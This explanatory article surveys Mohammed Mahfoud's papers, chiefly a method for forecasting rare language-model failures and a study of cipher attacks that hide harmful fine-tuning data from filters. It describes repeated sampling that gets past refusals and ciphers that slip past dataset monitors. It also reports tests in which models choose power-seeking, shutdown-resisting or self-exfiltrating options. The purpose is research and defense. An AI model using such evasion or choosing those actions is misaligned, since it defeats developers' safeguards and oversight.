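# Mohammed Mahfoud's work on forecasting rare language model failures and detecting fine-tuning misuse

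## Who is Mohammed Mahfoud, and what has he worked on?

Mohammed Mahfoud is a machine learning researcher who co-wrote two papers in 2025 on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) addresses customers who use a company's training service to teach a model harmful behavior and use ciphers to hide what they are teaching it. Both papers have co-authors at Anthropic, which develops Claude, but neither lists Mahfoud as an Anthropic employee.

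The bibliography site csauthors.net lists five papers on its page *Mohammed Mahfoud*, two from 2023 and three from 2025. He wrote all five with co-authors, and none presents his opinions separately, so each paper's claims belong to all its authors.

### His part in the two safety papers

The forecasting paper came out in February 2025 with ten authors. Mahfoud is listed fourth, and his affiliation is Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Eight of the others were at Anthropic and one was at UC Berkeley. A note on the first page marks Erik Jones and Meg Tong as equal contributors, but the paper has no statement of what each author did. In machine learning, the first authors have usually done most of the work and the last have usually supervised it, but a place in the middle of the list, like Mahfoud's, doesn't indicate a particular role.

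Mahfoud's role is better documented for the cipher paper, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, from August 2025. He is the second of six authors, with "Independent" as his affiliation. According to the paper's contribution statement, he gave advice and feedback on the research, outlined the paper's main contributions, helped plan supporting experiments, and co-led the writing and presentation with Jack Youstra. The statement credits the code and the main experimental discoveries to Youstra and Yang Yan. Youstra built the benchmark, the training pipeline and the monitor that the paper recommends, while Yan led the replication of an earlier attack and created the first evaluation framework. Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez, both of Anthropic, supervised the work, with Sharma as the primary supervisor. Henry Sleight of the research center Constellation supported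 coordination and computing resources and coached the team.

Those two began the project in MATS, a program that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security, and later continued it as contractors with Anthropic. The MATS page for the paper by Youstra and colleagues lists Mahfoud as an author but names only Youstra and Yan as fellows.

### His other research

Mahfoud's earlier papers concern decisions in environments that change without warning. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such programs rely on the rules of their environment staying fixed. In the paper's setting, the rules change abruptly at unknown times, so the program includes a detector for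 these changes. The detector runs many forecasters side by side, each using only the data since its own starting point. When a forecaster with a recent start outweighs the one that goes back to the last restart, the detector signals a change, and the program drops its old data and begins again. Reda Alami and Mahfoud share equal credit for the paper, which dates from April 2023, when Mahfoud was affiliated with the Technical University of Munich.

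By October 2023 Mahfoud was affiliated with Mila. In *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Alami, Mahfoud and Achab (2023) applied the same kind of detector to a simpler problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Their version ranks the options by a measure of risk instead of by average payoff. One such measure, the conditional value-at-risk, averages only the most extreme fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent of losses, so that rare disasters weigh more heavily than ordinary results. They proved that the program's total shortfall against the best available choices grows at most in proportion to √(KT), where T is the number of choices and K the number of changes. If changes stay few, the shortfall per choice shrinks over time. The proof assumes yes-or-no payoffs and changes large enough to detect. The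 forecasting paper also concerns the extreme end of a distribution, but uses different mathematics.

Mahfoud is first author of one paper, from March 2025, which is about predicting from tables of data rather than AI safety. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues, 2025) lists his affiliations as Mila and the Technical University of Munich. A decision tree takes a row of a table, such as one patient's record, through a chain of yes-or-no questions to a predicted category. Good trees are hard to find because there are so many candidates, about 56 trillion for a table with ten yes-or-no columns and at most four levels of questions. Most existing methods build a tree by picking whichever question looks best at each step. Mahfoud and colleagues instead trained a neural network to build whole trees, at each step choosing a column and a cutoff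 or else stopping. Training favors trees that fit the data and penalizes each extra question. The trained network then samples many plausible trees, the more probable ones more often, and the method averages their predictions. On four small standard datasets, single trees from this method had the highest test accuracy of the ten methods compared. Averages over 1,000 trees led on only two of the four, by margins smaller than the variation between runs. The gain was larger on diabetes records where the test patients differed from the training patients in body mass index, with 75.5 percent accuracy against 63.7 percent for the best competitor. ML Anthology's *Mahfoud, Mohammed* lists the paper under a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

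### Queries, refusals and jailbreaks

Both safety papers start from how a language model produces text. A query is an input to the model, such as a question or an instruction. Given a query, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Researchers call this sampling. Because the draws are random, the same query can produce different answers.

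Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this refusal, for example by presenting the request as part of a story or a school assignment.

Jones and colleagues treat refusal as a matter of probability. They found that a model that refuses a query on most attempts can still give useful instructions if someone samples enough answers. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behavior being tested. For many queries in their experiments, that chance was below 1 percent but not zero. If it is half a percent, a tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see a refusal and record a pass. Someone who samples 100 answers has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply, and with 1,000 answers the chance is above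 99 percent.

### The first problem: a small test can miss a rare failure

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it on a limited set of queries, called an evaluation set. Jones and colleagues say these sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. During deployment, when the public uses the model, it receives billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can happen regularly.

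If a model gives dangerous instructions in answer to one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of finding no failures, but a billion queries of the same kind would produce about 10,000. Finding no failures in 1,000 independent queries is also compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a much higher true rate of about three in 1,000.

Most faults matter little when they are rare. A chatbot that botches one recipe in 100,000 is still good, and an estimate of its average error rate is enough for its developer. But when a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs to know the chance of at least one bad answer among all the queries that people will send. That chance rises with every additional query, even if the model never changes.

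These failures can also occur without a malicious user. Businesses adapt a general model with a system prompt, a standing instruction to act, for example, as a health assistant or a sales adviser. Jones and colleagues also examined whether some of these prompts lead a model to choose misaligned actions, which conflict with its developers' intentions, such as resisting a shutdown or increasing its own power. A developer who tests a few hundred system prompts and sees no misaligned actions still knows little about whether any of the next 100,000 prompts would lead to one.

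Generating and checking millions or billions of test queries is too expensive, so Jones and colleagues propose extrapolating from a smaller test. Their Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the highest-risk test queries and extends it to larger numbers of queries. The forecasts account only for the difference in scale between testing and public use. They assume that the public asks the same kinds of questions as the testers, although a test can also fail because those questions differ.

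### The second problem: a customer can misuse permitted training

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. Several companies sell it through a fine-tuning API (application programming interface), a service that lets customers adapt a model without receiving its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs and picks settings such as the number of passes through the data. The company trains a copy of its model on these pairs, and the customer then sends queries to that copy.

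People have good reasons to fine-tune a company's model. A laboratory can train it on protein data that the original handled badly, and a firm can train a cheap model on an expensive one's answers (distillation) to get some of the quality at a lower price. Because the weights stay with the company that provides the model, it can inspect both the training data and every later query. It could not do so with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter in private.

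Training can also undo refusals. Youstra and colleagues cite earlier findings that even apparently harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behavior, since fine-tuning improves performance on the customer's task but does nothing by itself to preserve the earlier safety training. A customer with bad intentions can weaken it much more. Companies try to prevent this by automatically filtering each uploaded dataset and rejecting those with too much harmful content, but this works only if the filter can recognize what the examples mean.

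An attacker can use a cipher to hide harmful training examples from a filter or a human reviewer. The attacker first trains the model to read and write the cipher using innocent text, then adds harmful questions and answers written in it. These examples may look like scrambled letters or, with a subtler cipher, like ordinary lines of poetry in which the last words of the lines spell out the message. The finished model still refuses a dangerous question in plain English, so a quick check after training would find nothing wrong, but the model answers the same question when it is written in the cipher.

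The company cannot reject everything that looks strange. A biologist's file of protein sequences is also a long string of letters that most people cannot read, and a service that turned away such customers would be much less useful. Any defense has to catch harmful requests in codes that may be new to it, without blocking legitimate work. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark called CIFR to measure how well defenses do both. They used it to test probe monitors, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether a request is harmful.

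## How can a small test predict failures among far more queries?

When a developer samples one answer per query, they learn only whether that answer was a failure. If none of the answers fail, the developer can't tell which queries are more likely to produce a failure. Jones and colleagues instead use each query's elicitation probability, p(x), which is the probability that the model's answer to query x is a failure. This distinguishes a query with p(x) = 0.001 from one with p(x) = 10⁻¹², although both would almost certainly pass a single trial. If the highest values of p(x) climb steadily as a test grows, a developer can estimate how high they would climb among many more queries, even without having seen a failure.

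### Measuring the elicitation probability

Suppose a shop's chatbot must never approve a refund. A tester can pick one forbidden answer, such as "Your refund is approved," and calculate its probability by multiplying the model's next-word probabilities for the words in that sentence. This takes one pass through the model and works even when the probability is very small. But it misses every other wording, such as "We have approved your refund," so the result can be far below the total probability that the chatbot approves a refund.

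In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues either measured p this way or used the probability of one revealing word given the part of the answer before it. The single-word probability is larger, but it applies to a user who can write the beginning of the model's answer. In their multiple-choice tests of misaligned actions, p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option.

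The alternative is to sample many answers and measure the share that show the behavior. This includes the behavior in any wording, which is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes much more computation. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per query, or 500 on topics where fewer than ten queries had produced a hit. With 100 answers, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1 percent, and a query with p = 10⁻⁶ would need a million answers to produce one hit on average.

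The forecast needs only the highest values of p, so they suggest that testers could stop sampling early from unpromising queries. They also suggest importance sampling, which draws bad answers more often than the model would and then corrects the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later used more efficient estimates of this kind to predict worst-query risk on unseen queries.

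### Three measures of risk

All the forecasts rest on one quantity, Q(n), the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

P[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n.

Q(1,000), for example, marks off the riskiest thousandth of queries. Jones and colleagues derive three measures of deployment risk from it.

The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries:

max(p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)).

Their forecast for the maximum among n queries is Q(n), but the true maximum depends on which queries arrive. If the queries are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63 percent when n is large. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would therefore miss the actual maximum by some amount.

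The behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose p exceeds a threshold τ:

P[p(x) > τ].

The behavior frequency is 1/n′, where n′ is the value for which Q(n′) = τ. With a threshold τ such as 0.5, this measure counts only queries that produce the behavior routinely.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

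The product is the chance that every answer is acceptable. Aggregate risk can be high even if each query's risk is low. If p = 10⁻⁶ for each of three million queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is 95 percent.

Since this measure depends on all the queries, Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For each simulated query, they draw a random position in the ranking of queries by p. If the position falls within the top 1/m of the ranking, where m is the number of test queries, they take the value of p at that position from the forecast. Otherwise they take it from the test results.

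### Fitting and extending the line

A test of 1,000 queries gives little direct information about Q(100,000). The Gumbel-tail method estimates it by extrapolation, starting with a change of scale. Jones and colleagues convert each p to an elicitation score,

s = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, but while p must lie between 0 and 1, s can take any value. A p of 10⁻⁶ becomes −2.63, 10⁻⁴ becomes −2.22, and 0.5 becomes 0.37.

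They then take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate, for each one, the fraction S of all queries that would score higher. They don't give the rule for this estimate in the text. According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the plotted points fit a standard rule, which assigns the fraction i/(m + 1) to the i-th highest of m scores. By this rule, if the test has 1,000 scores, about one query in 1,000 would score above the highest, and about one in 100 would score above the tenth highest.

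Through these ten points they fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared vertical distances between points and line:

log S = a·s + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let s(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, so

log(1/n) = a·s(n) + b,

s(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Undoing the change of scale gives the forecast, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n))). The published paper's formula for s(n) contains log n − b, but the minus sign is an error. With it, the forecast would generally miss the points that determine the line. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with a plus sign.

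Substituting one formula into the other shows what the straight line implies for p itself:

−log Q(n) = C·n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a).

This is a power law. Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, which is less than 1. As −log Q(n) shrinks toward zero, Q(n) rises toward 1.

### A worked example

Take an invented test of 1,000 queries in which the highest p is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. These two points, standing in for the full ten, give Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁴ and Q(100) = 10⁻⁶. Between them −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The forecast repeats that drop for each further factor of ten:

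| Number of queries, n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | forecast |

The growth in p itself slows, from a hundredfold over the first step to about twentyfold over the next and about eightfold over the last. Continuing the hundredfold growth would give a p of 0.01 at 10,000 queries and an impossible value of 1 at 100,000.

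The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 51,000 has a p above 1 percent, which is the behavior frequency at that threshold. The aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 12 percent. This is higher than the 1.7 percent forecast for the worst query because many moderately risky queries add to the total.

An ordinary test, in which the model answers each query once, would probably have shown no failures. The ten riskiest queries have a p of at most 10⁻⁴ each, and the other 990 have at most 10⁻⁶ each, so the chance of any failure is below 10 × 10⁻⁴ + 990 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.2 percent. Even 100 sampled answers per query would be too few to measure these values, so the tester would have to compute p directly from the model's word probabilities.

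The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest p in the test had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.0003 instead of 0.017, a fiftyfold difference. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any single one, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries are in the test.

### Why the tail might be straight

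The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable pattern as the sample grows, the pattern must belong to one of three families. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), a review, lists which distributions lead to which family:

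- Distributions whose tails fall off as a power of the value lead to the Fréchet family, in which huge outliers are common.
- Distributions whose tails fall off exponentially, or in a similar way such as the bell curve's, lead to the Gumbel family.
- Distributions that approach a hard upper limit as a power of the remaining distance lead to the Weibull family.

The forecasting method assumes the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the fraction of values above s is

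S(s) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)).

Far out in the tail, e^(−(s − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε when ε is tiny. So log S(s) is approximately −(s − μ)/β, a straight line in s with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

Jones and colleagues have a less formal reason to expect this family for their scores in particular. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the models' average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. The error is −log of the probability that a model gives to the correct text. Searching more queries for the one with the highest p is also a kind of optimization, so they suggest, as intuition rather than proof, that −log p might fall in a similar way as n grows.

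*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) provides separate evidence that the choice of scale matters. Zhou studied toxicity scores, which also lie between 0 and 1, for text from four open-weight models. On the raw scores, the estimated tails looked very heavy, and the standard tail model fitted three of the four models badly. Zhou then converted each score p to log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the limits at 0 and 1. After the conversion, the estimates of tail shape lay between −0.18 and 0, where 0 is the Gumbel value and negative numbers indicate an upper limit. For two of the models, however, the uncertainty range excluded 0. Zhou's data and conversion differ from those of Jones and colleagues, so this supports using an unlimited scale more than it supports their exact straight line.

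### Why the theory does not guarantee a straight line

Jones and colleagues argue that scores needn't follow a Gumbel distribution themselves, as long as their maxima tend toward one. That condition is too weak to justify a long extrapolation. Maxima from a normal distribution also tend toward a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal distribution's tail bends steadily downward. Far enough out, any short stretch of that curve looks nearly straight, so a line that fits well between 100 and 1,000 queries can still be badly wrong at a billion.

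Schwarzer and Niekum work out when the forecast errs in each direction. It tends to be too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, as they do in a bell curve. The same happens if scores have a ceiling because no wording of a query can push p above, say, 5 percent. The forecast tends to be too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies.

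They also found that the method tends to overestimate when the tail is perfectly straight. The rule i/(m + 1) gives each top score its average fraction, but the line is fitted on a log scale, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. On that scale, the highest score is on average rarer than its assigned position. The fitted line of score against rarity is therefore too steep, and its extension rises too fast.

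Looking at the points isn't enough to tell whether the tail is straight, because a few extreme values can fit the wrong shape well. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 extreme scores per condition, Zhou found a large difference in tail shape, 0.28, between a model and the same model with noise added to its inputs. A standard test did not detect a poor fit, but the difference fell to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts per condition. The Gumbel-tail method uses ten scores, compared with the pilot's 100 per condition.

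### The log-normal baseline

Jones and colleagues test whether focusing on the tail helps by comparing their method with a simpler one that uses every test query. This log-normal baseline assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve, or equivalently that −log p follows a log-normal distribution. It fits the curve using the mean and standard deviation of the m scores, then computes the expected maximum of n draws from it. For aggregate risk, it repeatedly draws values from the same curve.

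The baseline uses all the data, so one odd query affects it less. But most of that data comes from ordinary, low-risk queries, which the baseline uses to estimate how rare the riskiest ones are. It also assumes that the tail thins as quickly as a bell curve's. A bell curve through the two points of the worked example would give a p of 0.007 at 100,000 queries, less than half the Gumbel-tail forecast of 0.017. In practice the baseline's curve doesn't have to pass through the highest scores, so the gap can be much larger, with the baseline's forecast either above or below the Gumbel-tail one.

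### The same kinds of queries in the test and in public use

Both methods treat the test and deployment queries as independent draws from the same distribution, so new jailbreaks or new uses of the model after release can make either forecast wrong.

Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the samples here are different prompts, not repeated answers to one prompt. The power law may therefore reflect differences among the prompts more than variation in the model's answers to a given prompt. A line fitted to one collection of prompts might not hold for another, even with the same model.

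A forecast can be far too low even when the test queries are drawn from the same distribution as the deployment queries, as Schwarzer and Niekum show. Suppose that one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95 percent chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 deployment queries would contain about five. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores carry no information about the trick.

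## How accurate are the forecasts, and what do they leave out?

Jones and colleagues checked the Gumbel-tail method by generating far more queries than a forecast needs, fitting the line to a small share of them, and comparing the resulting forecast with the rest. They tested requests for dangerous instructions and choices between aligned and misaligned actions, using versions of Claude from 2024. The method beat the log-normal baseline in most comparisons. Some of its errors were still very large, and errors could be larger in real deployment because conditions there differ from the experiments.

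### Requests for dangerous instructions

The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had fine-tuned not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. For most of the tests, they computed the probability that each remaining query would produce one fixed sentence giving the information. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which can continue a text but haven't been trained as assistants.

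For each substance, the researchers split the queries into as many separate pairs of sets as possible. Each pair had a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a set of 10,000 to 90,000 queries that simulated deployment.

For worst-query risk, the mean log error was 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so if the forecast is one in a million, the true value might be one in 20,000 or one in 50 million. Still, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have had a mean log error of at least 3.5, or a factor of about 3,000, which is too large for them to be useful.

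Jones and colleagues also report a success rate of 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. That figure is based on a single forecast for each combination of substance and model, because 100,000 queries are only enough for one pair of sets that large. Larger tests generally made the forecasts more accurate. Between tests of 100 and 1,000 queries, the method's mean log error fell by about 0.7, while the baseline's fell by less than 0.1.

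The direction of an error matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, while the baseline did so 72 percent of the time. The baseline's underestimates also tended to be larger.

The other two measures of risk gave the method a wider lead:

| Measure | Gumbel-tail log error | Baseline log error |
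|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 300) |

For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word alone and made forecasts only from tests in which no query had crossed the threshold. The baseline did so badly because a modest error in estimating the highest scores becomes an enormous error in estimating how rare a given score is. When they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the Gumbel-tail error halved to about 0.4, while the baseline's barely changed. This suggests that much of the Gumbel-tail error came from which queries happened to be in each test set. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error by averaging.

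To study aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had. In some simulations, at least one harmful answer was likely even though no single query was likely to produce one.

### Counting any answer that gives the information

All of these results concern a fixed sentence or a single word. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted those that contained the key word. This is still an approximation, because a useless answer can also contain the key word. The deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries. The experiment also left out substances for which one of the first 100 queries already succeeded at least half the time, because that risk is obvious without a forecast.

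The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. These errors are much smaller than those in the main experiment, partly because sampling can't detect very small probabilities, which limits how large the log errors can be. The absolute error is less clear because the paper gives 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in an appendix. The baseline couldn't make forecasts here because too many queries had produced no hits.

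When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a deployment query did, the forecast gave advance warning 75 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how often it gave false warnings, and a developer would need both numbers to decide how much to trust a warning.

### Choices between two actions

In the experiments on misaligned actions, the queries for a given question differed only in the system prompt placed before it. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of these prompts, covering 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones. It also wrote the 107 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. There were 41 questions on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation and 33 on self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its weights or other important information elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would resist or accept a temporary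 shutdown for updates. The same version of Sonnet then answered the questions.

The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Some of this accuracy came from easy cases. If a system prompt in the test already makes the misaligned option 95 percent likely, the worst prompt in deployment must make it 95 to 100 percent likely, which leaves little room for error. Forecasts are harder and more useful when no prompt in the test exceeds 50 percent. In those cases the gap was narrower, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the baseline.

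Jones and colleagues also combined answers to questions in groups of ten, to measure a general tendency instead of a response to one scenario. The method had no clear advantage over the baseline on these combined scores. Its mean absolute error was 0.07 against the baseline's 0.06, and its log error was 0.10 against 0.14. It again did far better on behavior frequency, with a log error of 1.05 against 4.10.

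### Dividing a red-teaming budget

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and developers often have another model write the attacks. Jones and colleagues asked whether their forecasts could help decide between spending a fixed budget on many queries from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku and spending it on 10 to 100 times fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, they forecast which option would find the query with the higher elicitation probability.

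The forecasts picked the better option in 63 percent of 223 settings. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54 percent of the time. When the actual results differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time, but the paper gives no majority baseline for that group, so it isn't clear how much they improved on one. The forecasts also tended to be too high, more so the further they extrapolated. Haiku's forecasts had to extrapolate to 10 to 100 times as many queries as Sonnet's, so this bias would favor Haiku.

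In a summary on Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues report the 86 percent, the comparison of 0.05 with 0.12, and the 79 percent. These figures match the paper, but the summary omits the 72 percent, the narrower gap and the 63 percent.

### The gap between the experiments and real use

The most basic limit is what the experiments measured. Testing for a fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues offer the experiment with sampled answers as a check on this, and its results support them, though it covers one model and much smaller deployments. They also concede that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does when it writes freely. They claim only that those questions show the method can also work when nobody is attacking the model.

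Each forecast also comes from a line fitted to ten scores and is a single number with no range around it, so a developer can't tell a good forecast from one that is wrong by a factor of thousands. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, testing how well the line fits in each case, and modeling whether the test set has captured the tail.

The attackers in the experiments also drew their queries from a fixed set of instructions, whereas real attackers can read a refusal, change their approach and share what works. Jones and colleagues reply that for many risks past queries may resemble future ones, so a developer can build the test from earlier usage or a small public trial. This is reasonable for ordinary customers but much less convincing for jailbreaks, because old queries don't include new techniques.

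No deployment in the experiments was more than about a thousand times larger than its test, because finding the true values for billions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six powers of ten instead of three.

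In the earlier worked example, extending the line to a billion queries gives a worst-query risk of about 45 percent. If the highest probability in the test were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be only about 2 percent. Those two forecasts could lead to opposite decisions about a release, even if the tail is straight.

### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families.

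With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. This is a harsh test, since it uses less than half as many prompts as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues and takes each figure from the model's worst size. It also measures one word, not the harm of a whole answer. Still, the errors were all underestimates, which are the dangerous kind, whereas forecasts in the Claude experiments tended to be too high.

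The direction of the error varied with the score and the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum also used 5,000 WildChat examples to forecast five properties of the conversations, such as the length and toxicity of the answers, for 50,000 examples. For four of the five, the forecasts were too high on average. With a score based on offensive words, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test were too low on average when the test had 1,000 prompts and too high when it had 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method with one fixed safety margin.

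Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast fits it better. In a game where a small Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained this way might get a lower risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer. They sampled longer answers from a trained model to check for this and found no leaks.

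### Release decisions and live monitoring

Jones and colleagues propose that, before releasing a model, a developer estimate how many queries the public will send, forecast the risk at that number, and fix the model if the risk is too high. Even a rough forecast could be more informative than an ordinary test with no failures.

They also suggest monitoring a model after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries, refit the line as more queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would avoid some of the problems with testing before release, since the data would come from actual users and the developer would see if the line stopped being straight. But the developer would have to keep estimating elicitation probabilities, which takes a lot of compute unless a fixed phrase can stand in for the harm.

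Neither the paper nor the summary on Anthropic's website reports that a laboratory has used the forecasts in a release decision. OpenAI has a related procedure, deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model will misbehave in conversations like those it will have once released. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this procedure loses precision when the behavior is very rare, which is the case forecasting is meant to handle.

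### Other ways to measure rare failures

Several other methods also estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling, but they estimate different quantities. Some estimate how often a random input causes a failure, and others estimate how often the model's answer to a fixed input is harmful.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's most likely output. They drew inputs from eight artificial sources of text, such as strings of Spanish words. Their models were tiny, with one to four layers, so they could run more than four billion inputs to find the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated those rates from about 65,000 runs.

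Importance sampling, applied here to inputs instead of answers, gave the best results. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extending it into the tail. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. They remain interested in it because importance sampling requires finding at least one input that causes the failure, which sometimes can't be done. Their experiments were far from realistic chatbot use, since they drew each input token independently and the behavior was a single token. Jones and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own, and they extended its aim to more realistic queries and longer answers.

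*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same single-token problem and proposes a new way to score such estimates. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes effort. Log error, the main accuracy measure for the Gumbel-tail forecasts, penalizes both errors equally.

Eshra and colleagues also vary the input, but their method needs only a model's answers, so it can test commercial models. It moves step by step toward prompts that cause worse behavior and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. They used it to measure extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models, not to estimate what happens in public use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

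*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is about how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

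They found that checking only a model's greedy answer, built from its top choice at each step, can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, without any jailbreak, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

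Angell and colleagues describe their method as a complement to the forecasts, because it can replace the fixed sentence with an estimate that covers any harmful wording. They predicted worst-query risk on unseen queries well, but the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the test, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. Predicting risk at that scale is much easier than forecasting it for a deployment a hundred times larger than the test.

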